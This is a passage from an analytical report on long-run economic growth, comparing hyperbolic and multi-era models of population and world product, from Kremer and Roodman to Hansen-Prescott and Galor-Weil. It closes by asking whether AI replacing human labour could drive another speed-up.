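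### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster had a curve and a loose idea about cooperation, and the economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two assumptions. As Collins (2013) explains them in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, more people have more ideas, and in a Malthusian world only better technology lets the population rise. The argument takes three lines, where P is population, A is technology and Y is output.

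1. People produce ideas: growth rate of A = g × P
2. Ideas raise output: Y = A × P^a, where a is below 1 because land is fixed
3. Output raises population until income per person is back at subsistence, m: Y / P = m

Putting line 2 into line 3 gives A = m × P^(1−a). A 1 per cent improvement in technology therefore supports 1/(1−a) per cent more people, which is 3 per cent if a is two-thirds. With line 1, this becomes

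growth rate of P = g/(1−a) × P

This is the hyperbolic equation from the start of the report, with B = 1, and von Foerster's fit implies B = 1.01.

Line 1, the unusual step, depends on ideas being nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for anyone else. A village that works out a better plough can easily show it to every other village, so an inventor in a world of 400 million people helps a hundred times as many as an inventor in a world of 4 million. But line 1 also assumes that ideas never get harder to find. Suppose that each time technology doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate took eight times as many people. With a at two-thirds, population also rises eightfold when technology doubles, so the two effects cancel, B is zero and growth is only exponential. Whether Kremer's mechanism predicts acceleration therefore depends on how quickly ideas get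 harder to find, which is difficult to measure for the Stone Age.

Kremer also tested the idea without a time series. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another, and no technology could pass between them until European sailors arrived. Kremer found that among such isolated societies, those that started with larger populations had faster technological change and population growth. This is good evidence that population size matters for innovation, since nobody chose the sizes. But it rests on a handful of cases, and large continents also have more kinds of plants, animals and climates than small islands, which could also explain some of the difference.

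Hyperbolic population growth ended because of line 3. During the industrial era, rising output stopped leading to more children and began to raise income per person instead. After that, the case for one long acceleration had to rest on output rather than population.

### Roodman's model of output with chance in it

Roodman models world product instead of population because he thinks it better indicates a society's capacity to innovate, and because its growth has slowed less. He starts from the equation growth rate = s × y^B and adds randomness. Plagues, wars and inventions push output off its path, and the effects last because later growth depends on the size already reached. In the model, a shock like the Black Death delays all later growth. He uses stochastic calculus, which financial economists also use to value stock options.

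The model has a B of about 0.55 when fitted to world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019, which means the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, each time the economy doubles. Roodman then simulated thousands of alternative histories, each starting from the 1.6 billion dollars of 10,000 BCE. In one of the paths he plotted, the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. Real history lies mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

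He had hoped that adding randomness to the model would make infinite output a possibility instead of a certainty, but it remained almost certain. For an economy starting in 10,000 BCE, the model gives only a 1 in 100 million chance that output never explodes, and the median date of the explosion is 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date is 2047, give or take 16 years.

The date of 2047 looks early because the model calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy alone, and the economy of 2019 was growing much more slowly than its size implied. If we ignore chance, an economy growing at rate r reaches infinity after 1/(B × r) years. For that to take 28 years with B at 0.55, growth in 2019 would have to be about 6.5 per cent. World product had doubled since 2000, which means it grew by a little under 4 per cent a year. At 3.5 per cent, the same formula gives 52 years,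 and infinity in about 2071.

Roodman used the model to check whether the Industrial Revolution was a break or an ordinary fluctuation. He fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual world product in 1820, 741 billion dollars, was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. He repeated the exercise for other dates, each time using all the earlier data, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, the percentiles of the actual values would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and any given three in a row would all exceed 90 only one time in a thousand. The percentiles of all four values since 1990, however, are low.

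Roodman accepts that growth in the 19th century broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. The first result favours something like Hanson's separate industrial mode. The second does not, since Hanson's preferred model also forecast faster growth after 2000 than occurred.

### Why economists don't expect an infinite economy

Roodman shows that his equation is a special case of the standard growth models, provided that technology, like machinery, comes from investing part of output. His example starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and an output of 1. Over a generation, investment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output becomes 4. In the next generation, investment is four times as large and adds four units to each input,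 making six, so output becomes 6 × 6 = 36. In the third, investment adds 36 units to each input, and output becomes 42 × 42 = 1,764. Over the three generations, output grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold.

Robert Solow, whose 1950s model is still the standard one, avoided this by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Growth then settles to a steady pace, which is roughly what industrial countries had experienced for a century. Solow accepted models in which output eventually exceeds any limit, but not those in which it exceeds every limit by a fixed date. But as Roodman points out, his assumption implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast it invents things.

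If a formula goes to infinity, something it leaves out must become important first. Roodman names a few candidates. His equation assumes that inventions spread around the world instantly. Real ones take years to adopt, and with such delays output becomes enormous but stays finite. The equation also leaves out natural resources. When he added them to a simulation and let economic activity use them up, the take-off exhausted them and output collapsed. People also change their behaviour, which is how the population formula failed. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* dates the change in the population trend to about 1966, when the world had some 3 billion people.

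Roodman quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard a singularity in a formula as a sign that the system is about to change its behaviour. He similarly takes the infinity in his own model as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods and could leap or crash. He does not read its date of 2047 any more literally than von Foerster's date of Friday, 13 November 2026.

### What the ancient figures rest on

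Every fit described so far needs estimates of the population thousands of years ago. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, reports in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE derive, as far as he can tell, from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

The other series give little independent support, because they share their sources. De Long followed Kremer in relying on the McEvedy and Jones atlas, as Hanson (2000) notes. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, adds that Maddison also drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. Where Hanson's and Roodman's series agree about ancient populations, it is largely because both depend on the same atlas.

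An error in one population estimate can determine whether the data show acceleration. With Roodman's figures, population doubled on average every 1,860 years between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, and every 1,090 years between then and 1500, an acceleration that the hyperbolic account predicts. But if the population in the year 1 was 252 million instead of 168 million, half as large again, the first doubling time falls to 1,670 years, the second rises to 1,880, and the acceleration disappears. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote the longest reply to Garfinkel's post, agreed that an error of this size is quite possible and that the real one could be much larger.

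Garfinkel therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on the atlas. Laboratories can date charcoal, seeds and bones by measuring how much of their radioactive carbon has decayed since the organism died. More people leave more remains, so the number of dated finds from each century is a rough index of population. Garfinkel went through several datasets of these finds, which he believed no economist had analysed. Many regions show a spell of rapid growth between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, which archaeologists usually attribute to the start of intensive farming there. He judged that the best-grounded datasets are at least weakly in tension with a hyperbolic trend.

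In 2016 the astronomer Jabran Zahid and the archaeologists Erick Robinson and Robert Kelly published the most direct comparison of foragers with farmers. They estimated from radiocarbon dates that forager populations in what are now Wyoming and Colorado grew at the same long-run rate as those of early farmers in Europe, about 0.04 per cent a year, or one doubling every 1,750 years. This fits poorly with Hanson's account, in which the hunting mode is more than a hundred times slower. If foragers grew as fast as farmers, something other than farming had raised the growth rate, perhaps the warmer climate after the ice age. The finding also fits poorly with the hyperbolic account, in which the rate should have risen as populations grew.

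Counts of radiocarbon-dated finds are an uncertain guide to population. Old material has had longer to rot, so fewer finds survive from earlier periods even where the population was stable. Researchers correct for this, but the correction is itself an estimate. Christiano doubts the counts around the start of farming, the period that matters here, because people who settle down to farm also change what they make and leave behind, so a jump in finds need not mean a jump in people. Garfinkel put the chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for choosing between the two accounts at about one in three.

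### The dispute over Garfinkel's conclusion

Garfinkel concluded that there is very little empirical support for a hyperbolic trend before the Industrial Revolution. Growth certainly rose in the surrounding centuries, but a single transition explains the rise at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers. He also thinks that Kremer's first line exaggerates the role of invention. Much of the growth of farming societies came from clearing new land, spreading existing crops and animals to new places, and accumulating draft animals.

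His statistical evidence is an estimate of B for population up to 1700. He said in the discussion below the post that the 95 per cent range runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth, but excludes Kremer's value of 1. Roodman replied that the question to test is whether B is above zero, since any positive value makes growth accelerate and eventually produces a singularity.

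That is correct, but how soon the singularity arrives depends heavily on B. If the growth rate r is 0.1 per cent a year, the formula 1/(B × r) puts the singularity 1,000 years away when B is 1, 2,000 years away when B is 0.5 and 10,000 years away when B is 0.1. A range from −0.2 to 0.5 covers a world with no singularity, one with a singularity in the distant future, and one not very different from Roodman's. The data before 1700 are not good enough to distinguish these cases, and Garfinkel says that their poor quality weakens his result as much as anyone else's.

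Christiano thought the continuous account should be favoured at the outset because it is simpler. Hanson's model has more adjustable parameters, which make it easier to fit any data, including noise, so it must fit considerably better to be equally credible. Christiano added that the growth rate has clearly accelerated since 1500, the only period with fairly reliable figures, and that three exponentials with sudden jumps between them fit this period terribly.

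He also thought that Garfinkel had attacked only a small part of the evidence. On the hyperbolic view, a period counts by how many times the economy doubled, not by its length in years. World product doubled about 7.4 times between 10,000 BCE and 1500 and 7.1 times between 1500 and 2000, so the last five centuries count for nearly as much as the previous 115. Throwing out the doubtful figures between the years 1 and 1500 removes some evidence for acceleration but also some against it, since growth was slower in the first millennium than before, when it should have been faster.

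Garfinkel replied that the period after 1500 is weaker evidence for one long acceleration than it seems. A changeover from farming to industry, spread over several centuries and many countries, would also look like acceleration, and there is no reason to expect it to follow the sum of two neat exponentials. Some of the early surge was a one-time gain from potatoes and maize, which came from the Americas and fed many more people in Europe, Africa and Asia. The figures are also still poor. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent.

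The statistical dispute reflects a disagreement about how much weight to give historians' descriptions. Garfinkel finds separate eras plausible because the societies differed so much. Nomadic foragers cannot accumulate capital as farmers can, and farmers got their energy from plants and muscles rather than coal. Christiano accepts this for farming, where the food people grew could overtake the food they found, but he thinks historians have too many explanations for the rise of industry. If education, trade, energy and law each improved at its own pace, their combined effect would be smooth, so a jump needs a reason for them all to change at once. Garfinkel believes they did change within the same few centuries, though he admits nobody has a fully satisfying explanation.

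Christiano has the stronger argument about simplicity, but Roodman's test shows that the simple model fails at 1820. Roodman conceded this in the discussion, writing that accelerations may be best seen as episodes. He praised the radiocarbon evidence for suggesting that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. He still objected that he had seen no simple theory of growth that produces episodes by itself.

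### A break around 1700

Later work on population also finds a break, this time inside a curve that accelerates. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted von Foerster's curve to newer estimates running from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Victor Yakovenko is a physicist at the University of Maryland. He found that growth was close to exponential until about 3000 BCE, with the population multiplying by 2.7 every 2,800 years, a doubling time of some 1,900 years. (His abstract gives 2,080 years instead of 2,800, but only 2,800 agrees with his other fitted values.) After 3000 BCE growth gradually sped up, and he describes the whole period up to 1700 with one formula:

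growth rate = (1/T) × (1 + P/N)

Here T is 2,800 years and N is 390 million people. When the population is far below N, the second term hardly matters and the growth rate is nearly constant. When the population is far above N, the second term dominates and growth is hyperbolic. The transition requires no special event, as one would expect from the continuous account.

With its constants unchanged, this formula reaches infinity in the year 3130 and gives a population of about 800 million today. Actual population rose above the formula's curve from about 1700. To fit the data after that, Yakovenko keeps the same form but needs new constants, with T at 593 years and N at 443 million, which move the date of infinity to 2030. In his curves, the growth rate jumps from 0.09 to 0.39 per cent a year at the break. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels.

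The evidence for an industrial break is stronger than the evidence for acceleration before it. In his fitted curve, the growth rate rose about two and a half times over more than 11,000 years, then fourfold at one date. The acceleration before 1700 also depends on the ancient figures that Garfinkel and Christiano both distrust, while the data are better around the break. Roodman's test, which used output and a different method, also found a departure from the earlier trend by 1820.

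Yakovenko's forecasts for this century should get much less weight than his account of the past. He expects population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, rather than approach infinity, and to fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. But population was already 8.06 billion in 2023 and growing by a little under 1 per cent a year. At that rate it would pass his peak in about 2026, so the forecast looks wrong unless growth stops almost at once. A similar earlier study, *Footprints to singularity*, expected a peak of between 7.2 and 7.6 billion no later than 2023.

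Such failures are a warning about curve-fitting in general, because a flexible enough formula can describe almost any past. *Global population* finds several turning points since the end of the ice age, including the fall of the Roman Empire. According to IFLScience's *Seen reports that the global population is set to halve by 2064*, the physicists Kostya Trachenko and Alessio Zaccone have one equation that describes every phase of population growth since the Neolithic, when farming began. Zaccone told Gizmodo, in *The global population could crash by 2064, new model suggests*, that the crash in the headlines was an illustration, not a forecast. Roodman argued in his reply to Garfinkel that if a model can attribute every miss to random error, then an S-shaped curve fits human history, and so does the skyline of Manhattan. His own model has the advantage of specifying how large the errors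 should be, so it can be shown to fail.

### What each account implies for another speed-up

Over very long periods the two accounts nearly coincide. In Hanson's preferred fit, world product doubled 8.9 times under hunting, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times with the change to farming. A single hyperbola that produced the same changes would have a B of 7.9 / 8.9, or 0.89. The same calculation for farming and industry gives 7.2 / 7.6, or 0.95. Hanson's growth rates therefore rise in steps, but on average they rise with world product about as fast as in Kremer's curve.

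Extrapolating a series of separate eras also leads to a singularity. Roodman noticed that Hanson extrapolated only one step, to an economy that doubles in days or weeks, when the same logic allows more. If that mode lasted for nine doublings of 2.3 weeks each, it would end in about five months. The next mode, 150 times as fast, would last one day, and the one after that about ten minutes. All the remaining eras would fit into the same five months. As before, the sensible conclusion is that the pattern must fail somewhere.

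The accounts differ on what should be visible beforehand. With continuous acceleration, each doubling of world product brings somewhat faster growth, so a speed-up should show in the figures early. In Christiano's version, which allows for chance, each doubling carries a significant probability of acceleration. If growth comes in eras, the growth figures can look steady for a long time and show no sign of a new mode until some fast-growing sector has become large. Steady growth since 1990 is therefore a problem for the continuous account but is expected in the middle of an era.

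If the Industrial Revolution is the only well-documented speed-up, as Garfinkel holds, and if it happened for reasons that need not recur, then history gives less reason to expect another than Kremer's or Hanson's patterns suggest. Garfinkel does not conclude that another is unlikely, because he thinks the old data are too poor to support a confident claim either way.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has argued that the case for another speed-up holds whether past growth was a series of eras or one long acceleration. Christiano's comments give a reason, which is that under either account growth has risen enormously, and not just at a single moment. That is enough to undermine the common assumption that the next century will resemble the past few decades.

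Roodman describes an ordinary forecast in which world growth settles at 2.5 per cent a year or less this century, because population stops growing and poorer countries run out of advanced technology to copy. He considers this forecast reasonable, but his hyperbolic model allows such extreme outcomes that giving it even a small weight noticeably raises the odds of an explosion in growth. He thinks AI would be the most plausible cause of one. Christiano described his own reading of the historical record as "maybe, maybe not", so he looks mainly at what is happening in technology.

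## What do economic models say caused farming and industry to take over?

A sum of exponentials and a hyperbola both fit the record of world product fairly well, but neither explains why factories spread after 1800 rather than in 1400 or 2200. Explaining that requires a model of what people gain by changing how they produce. Economists have built several such models for the Industrial Revolution and fewer for the start of farming, and they disagree about whether either change had to happen. Roodman complained that he knew of no simple theory of growth that produces separate episodes by itself, but a model from the late 1990s produces at least one.

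### A farm technology and a factory technology

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, assume that people know two ways of making the same good. (Gary Hansen, of UCLA, is a different economist from Robin Hanson. Edward Prescott worked at the University of Chicago and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.) One way, the Malthus technology, is the family farm, which needs land as well as workers and capital. The other, the Solow technology, is the factory, which needs only workers and capital. In the version they simulated,

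farm output = A × K^0.1 × N^0.6 × T^0.3

factory output = B × K^0.4 × N^0.6

where K is capital, N is the number of workers, T is land, and A and B measure how good each technology is. Nobody can make more land, so doubling the workers and capital on farms raises farm output by only 62 per cent. Doubling them in factories doubles factory output.

Both technologies improve steadily, for reasons outside the model. In each 35-year generation, A rises by 3.2 per cent and B by 51.8 per cent, or about 0.09 and 1.2 per cent a year. The model produces an industrial revolution even though these rates, people's tastes and the law never change.

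Whether anyone builds a factory depends on cost. If the wage is w and the rent on a unit of capital is r, the cheapest way of making one unit of the good in a factory costs

(r/0.4)^0.4 × (w/0.6)^0.6 / B

The good sells for 1, so factories open once B is larger than (r/0.4)^0.4 × (w/0.6)^0.6. Until then the economy is Malthusian, so w, r and the level B must reach all stay constant. Since B keeps rising, it eventually reaches that level, and Hansen and Prescott conclude that the transition is inevitable.

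Suppose the cost and price of factory goods just match in a certain generation. One generation earlier, the goods cost 1.5 times as much to make as they would have sold for. Two generations earlier they cost 2.3 times as much, and five generations earlier 8 times as much. None of this large improvement over 175 years appears in output records, because people didn't build factories that would have lost money.

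Hansen and Prescott took most of their numbers from history. They based the rate for A on England's population growth before 1800, which was about 0.3 per cent a year. They chose the rate for B so that income per person doubles every 35 years, as it did in rich countries after the Second World War. They had no good figures for labour's share of income in earlier centuries, so they set it at 60 per cent in both technologies. Their rule for population comes from data that the economist Robert Lucas collected. Population growth speeds up as people get richer, until living standards are twice their Malthusian level and the population doubles every generation. Then it slows, and it stops when people are 18 times as rich as in Malthusian times.

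In the simulation, output per worker stays flat while only farms exist. Then factories open, and within three generations less than 1 per cent of workers and capital remain on the farms. Growth in output per worker speeds up each generation towards its final rate, while the population surges and then levels off. The value of land falls relative to output, as it did in the United States, where farmland was worth 88 per cent of annual national output in 1870 and 9 per cent in 1990. The flat period fits England well, since real wages there were the same in 1264 as on average between 1750 and 1800. Output per hour in Britain, by contrast, rose 22-fold between 1780 and 1989.

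### A worked example, and a test

*On the Transition to Sustained Growth* (Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke, 2023) leaves capital out of its model, making it simple enough to work through by hand. For example, in a country where the population and farming methods stay the same, farm output might rise with the square root of the number of farmers, while a factory worker's output doubles every 35 years. When everyone farms, output per person is 100, but one more farmer adds only 50 to the harvest. Workers therefore start to leave for factories when a factory worker can make 50.

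| Years since the first factory | Output of a factory worker | Share of workers on farms | Output per person | Yearly growth in output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −70 | 12.5 | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| −35 | 25 | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| 0 | 50 | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| 35 | 100 | 25% | 125 | 1.2% |
| 70 | 200 | 6% | 213 | 1.7% |
| 105 | 400 | 2% | 406 | 1.9% |

Factory productivity doubles from each row to the next, before and after year 0. Nobody uses the factory technology until year 0, so its steady progress appears as a sudden change in output per person, which is flat before year 0 and within a generation is growing at more than half its final rate of 2 per cent.

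In this version, the share of workers on farms falls by the same percentage every year once the transition has begun. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke use this to estimate the starting date without any output figures. They measure how fast the share has fallen in recent decades and extrapolate back to the year when it would have been 100 per cent. This gives 1812 for the United Kingdom, 1874 for Japan, 1875 for the United States, 1965 for India and 1977 for China. The United Kingdom's date is close to the usual one for its industrial take-off, and Japan's falls soon after the Meiji restoration of 1868. In both the United Kingdom and the United States, output per person grew faster after the estimated date than before.

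The model fits France badly. It dates the start of France's transition to 1889 and has farm employment falling by 2.5 per cent a year, so about 75 per cent of French workers should still have been on farms in 1900. The real share was 41 per cent. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke also say that recent farm employment accounts for the whole path of growth since the transition, which is doubtful for Britain. If the model is right, the gap between current growth and its final rate should shrink as fast as farm employment's share does, halving about every 33 years. In the British output figures, the gap takes roughly 200 years to halve. The two rates look alike in the paper because it compares them as yearly factors, 0.979 and 0.997.

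The transition in Hansen and Prescott's simulation is too quick. After three generations, less than 1 per cent of workers are still on farms, compared with about 11 per cent at Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke's rate for Britain. A more serious weakness is that nobody in the model does anything to improve factories. B rises at its modern pace for centuries before the first factory opens, although engineers learned to make better steam engines and looms largely by building them and seeing what went wrong. The model also does not predict when the transition starts. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke point out that researchers in this tradition choose the start date from historical evidence and then set the parameters to match it.

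### Population, technology and schooling

In *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997), Oded Galor and David Weil, economists at Brown University, offer reasons why technology sped up and families got smaller, which Hansen and Prescott do not. Both reasons involve schooling. Galor and Weil combine the idea behind Kremer's model, that more people produce more ideas, with an argument Theodore Schultz made about farmers. Where methods have stayed the same for generations, children learn all they need by watching their parents. When methods change quickly, parents' knowledge goes out of date, and the children who do well are those who can judge new methods for themselves. Faster progress therefore makes education more valuable.

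Parents in the model care about their own consumption and the total income their children could earn. Suppose raising a child takes a tenth of a parent's working time and educating the child takes another tenth. A parent who can spare four-tenths can raise four uneducated children or two educated ones. Education is then worthwhile only if it more than doubles what a child will earn, which it does not do in a village where nothing changes.

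For thousands of years, then, the economy stays Malthusian, while a growing population makes technology improve slightly faster. Once the population is large enough, progress is fast enough that parents start to educate their children. Those children improve technology faster still, which makes education more valuable for their own children. At first, higher incomes let parents afford both more children and more schooling. Later, the rising value of education outweighs this income effect, and parents have fewer children.

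Western Europe followed this order. Total output grew by 0.3 per cent a year from 1500 to 1700 and by 0.6 per cent from 1700 to 1820, and population growth absorbed two-thirds of the output growth in both periods. From 1929 to 1990, population growth absorbed only a fifth of output growth. In England, births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Average schooling there rose from 2.3 years for people born just after 1800 to 5.2 years for those born in the early 1850s and 9.1 years for those born around 1900.

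Schooling had thus more than doubled before births began to fall, as the model requires. But so many things rose together in the nineteenth century that we cannot tell from these figures what caused what. The early cotton mills employed many children with hardly any schooling, and England made school compulsory in 1880, so some of the later rise came from law rather than parents' decisions. The model is appealing because it needs no outside push. Galor (2005), in *Unified Growth Theory*, judges the whole field by this standard, because a theory that describes only modern growth is inconsistent with most of human history.

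### Ideas against land

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked whether more people and more ideas are enough to guarantee an industrial revolution. His answer in Jones (1999), *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, which appeared in a journal in 2001, is that it depends on a race. New ideas raise output per person, while a growing population on the same land lowers it. He writes the number of new ideas in each period as

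new ideas = δ × (people looking for ideas)^λ × (ideas already known)^φ

where λ is below 1 because people duplicate one another's discoveries, φ is above zero if old ideas help with new ones, and δ is a constant. If land's share of output is one-third, incomes can rise for good only when λ/(1 − φ) is larger than one-third. In one of his simulations λ is 0.75 and φ is 0.5, which gives 1.5, so ideas win comfortably. If the inequality went the other way, technology would improve for ever, the population would grow for ever, and nobody would get any richer.

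Jones then fitted the model to population estimates going back to 25,000 BCE. In his simulation, people in the twentieth century produced 110,000 times as many new ideas in a year as people did at the start. A larger population accounts for a factor of 108, and help from earlier discoveries accounts for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from a rise in the share of output that goes to inventors, which in the model is also the share of workers who look for ideas. Jones interprets this as better property rights, such as patents that a court will enforce. When he took away the large improvement of the twentieth century, the Industrial Revolution came more than 300 years later. (He defines it as a large and sustained rise in living standards, so most of it falls in the twentieth century.)

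This result is weaker evidence for patents than it seems. Jones let the inventors' share vary to make the model match the population figures, rather than measuring property rights, so the share also reflects everything else that made people more inventive, including schools, printing, science and cheaper travel. Garfinkel and Christiano distrust those population figures. It is safer to conclude that, in this model, population growth and accumulated knowledge alone do not start modern growth at the time it actually began.

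Other models need an outside push to start growth. In a model by Lucas, and in an earlier one by Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura, stagnation and growth are both stable states of the same economy, which stagnates until something raises the return to education. Jones says that theorists may dislike such a result, but that historians who stress property rights and science may find it appropriate.

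### From foraging to farming

The transition to farming is harder to model because there is no wage or price data for it. Economists have mostly taken their explanations from archaeology. Farming began independently in several regions, including the Middle East, China and the Americas, within several thousand years after the last ice age. As far as anyone knows, it had never begun before, so the warmer and steadier climate is an obvious candidate for the cause. The anthropologist Mark Nathan Cohen argued instead that foragers had filled the land and had to turn to crops to feed themselves. Others think that people who gathered wild grain gradually got better at tending it, until it gave more food for a day's work than hunting did.

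Hansen and Prescott's approach, in which people do whichever work yields more, helps to compare these causes. A better climate and better seeds favour farming by raising what a field yields, and crowding favours it by lowering what foragers find. Crowding is the weakest of the three in a Malthusian world, because when foragers eat worse, fewer of their children survive, and their numbers fall until foraging yields what it did before. Crowding can bring on farming only where the population adjusts too slowly, for example because the large animals died out within a few generations.

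The same reasoning explains why people would take up farming even though it left them shorter and worse fed. The first families to farm gained from it, but population growth eventually used up the gain. By then there were far too many people for foraging to support, so they could not go back.

A switch from foraging to farming does not by itself explain why growth would have stayed faster afterwards. Farming needs land just as foraging does, so the switch should bring a burst of population growth and then a return to whatever pace improvements in farming allow. The radiocarbon evidence, which shows regional bursts of growth, looks rather like this. Hanson's farming mode requires a lasting change in the growth rate, and for that the larger farming population must also have made improvements faster.

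Day and Walter's *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* describes an economy that can pass through many phases as its population, technology and social infrastructure (roughly, the organisation that a large society needs) affect one another. The economy can switch to a new phase but, unlike in some other models of early growth, it can also collapse. Day and Walter calculate the probability of each kind of history, so the model treats farming and industry as possible outcomes, each with its own probability.

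### A minimum scale

Hanson thinks the simplest explanation for why the economy did not grow at the industrial rate 5,000 years ago is that each growth mode needs a minimum scale. A faster mode is impossible while the economy is too small, too thinly spread or too primitive. In a variation, somebody has to stumble on the new mode, and the number of chances to do so is proportional to the size of the economy. Either way, the change should come when the economy reaches roughly a certain size.

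The second version allows a rough calculation. If every person has the same small chance each year of finding the next mode, the chance of finding it during an era depends on the total person-years lived in that era. If the chance is instead proportional to output, it depends on the era's total world product. The table gives both totals, using Hanson's figures for hunting and Roodman's for the later eras. It measures output by the number of people it could keep alive at subsistence, and the industrial era starts in 1820.

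| Era | Trillions of person-years | Output, in trillions of years of subsistence income |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Farming | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Industry, up to 2026 | 0.6 | more than 6 |

The totals for hunting and farming are surprisingly close, given that hunting lasted about 170 times as long. If the chances of producing a new mode are proportional to output, industry has already had about five times as many as either earlier era without producing one, so that assumption now looks unlikely. Industry has had fewer chances than either era if they are proportional to population instead. With some 8 billion people alive, it would match farming's total in about 30 years and hunting's in about 90. These dates are not forecasts, because they are based on only two earlier eras.

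Minimum scale is also more a description than a cause, because Hanson does not say what a large economy can do that a small one cannot. Galor and Weil do, since in their model a larger population speeds up technological progress enough to make schooling worthwhile.

### Why Britain?

All the models so far treat the world, or a typical country, as one economy. Historians more often ask why industry began in Britain in the eighteenth century and not in China, the Netherlands or France. Hansen and Prescott mention this question only at the end of their paper. They accept that China may have had more useful knowledge at the time, and suggest that institutions and policies made the difference. A policy that holds down the productivity of factories delays the date when they become profitable, possibly forever.

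The economic historian Robert Allen argues that industry took over first in Britain because of an unusual set of prices. In the eighteenth century, British wages were high compared with the cost of capital and, above all, of coal. A machine that burned coal to save labour was therefore worth inventing there, but would have lost money where workers were cheap and fuel was expensive. The first steam engines wasted so much coal that they were worth using mainly at coal mines. British engineers spent decades cutting the waste, until engines were profitable almost everywhere and other countries adopted them. On Allen's account, industry might have come much later or somewhere else if prices had been different.

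Wages have opposite effects in Allen's account and in Hansen and Prescott's model. For Allen, cheap labour discourages people from building machines. In Hansen and Prescott's model, factories need workers too, so expensive labour makes factories less profitable. Between 1410 and 1510, when plague had cut the English population, real wages were more than 50 per cent above normal. In their formula, a wage 50 per cent higher raises the cost of factory goods by 28 per cent if the rent on capital stays the same, which delays the first factory by about 20 years. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke's version also brings the shift to industry forward where population grows faster, because crowded farms release workers cheaply.

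History seems to support Allen here, since the crowded, low-wage parts of Asia did not industrialize first. But his evidence is disputed. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that the women and children who spun yarn by hand in England earned little, and that their earnings did not rise much before spinning machines arrived. Spinning was one of the first trades to mechanize, so this finding is hard to reconcile with an explanation that starts from high wages.

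### Warning signs, and whether it could happen again

The models differ most in what a well-informed person could have noticed beforehand, and in whether they leave room for a further change.

| Explanation | What sets off the change | What one might notice beforehand | Room for another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two technologies | The new technology becomes cheaper than the old | Its cost falling steadily, with no effect on total output | Only if there is a third technology |
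| Population and schooling | Progress is fast enough for schooling to pay | Gradually faster population growth | No, growth settles down |
| Ideas against land | Enough people looking for ideas, and enough reward for them | Gradually faster growth | No, growth rises and then falls |
| Minimum scale | The economy reaches a certain size | A small sector growing much faster than the rest | Yes, if growth has not reached its limits |
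| Wages and coal | An unusual set of prices | Hardly anything, outside the places concerned | Perhaps, but with no pattern to forecast from |

Growth eventually slows in Jones's simulations because he assumes that rich people at some point stop having more children than needed to replace themselves. The population then stops growing, and so does the number of people looking for ideas. Income keeps rising, but by a smaller and smaller percentage. Any further speed-up in a model of this kind would need a source of ideas other than people.

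Hansen and Prescott's model has no third technology, and neither do the versions that Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke and others have built on it. One could be added in which machines do all the work, including making more machines. Firms would ignore the machines as long as they cost more than people, then adopt them quickly once they became cheaper, just as the farmers in the example moved to factories. The warning sign would be the price of having a machine do a job compared with the wage for the same job. Total output would give no warning. Since the model takes its technologies as given, it cannot be used to determine whether such machines are possible.

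Christiano made a similar argument about AI in the discussion below *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He thinks apparent jumps in growth usually come from a small group that has been outpacing everyone else for some time. An automated part of the economy that doubled every one to two years would add about 5 percentage points to yearly growth once it made up a tenth of the total, and about 10 points a year or two later. That would be abrupt by historical standards, though he did not expect it to be as abrupt as the fast "takeoff" that some AI researchers have in mind.

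In his 1998 essay on investment, Hanson had set a stricter condition, that a new technology could move the economy from a slow mode of growth to a fast one only by raising the rate of return a great deal. Both modes depend on the supply of capital. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience limits growth, because they would rather spend today than save for a modest return. In the fast mode, the return is so high that the world invests as much as its wealth allows.

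## What happens to growth when machines can replace human workers?

Ordinary machines have trouble producing the great rise in the return on investment that Hanson's 1998 essay requires, because each one needs somebody to use it. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the example of a world that keeps making more good laptops. They make people more productive until everyone has one, after which another adds nothing. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), human labour has always limited output in this way. Capital has grown roughly in line with output since the Industrial Revolution, but it earns only about a quarter of all income, so more machines explain only a small part of why people are richer.

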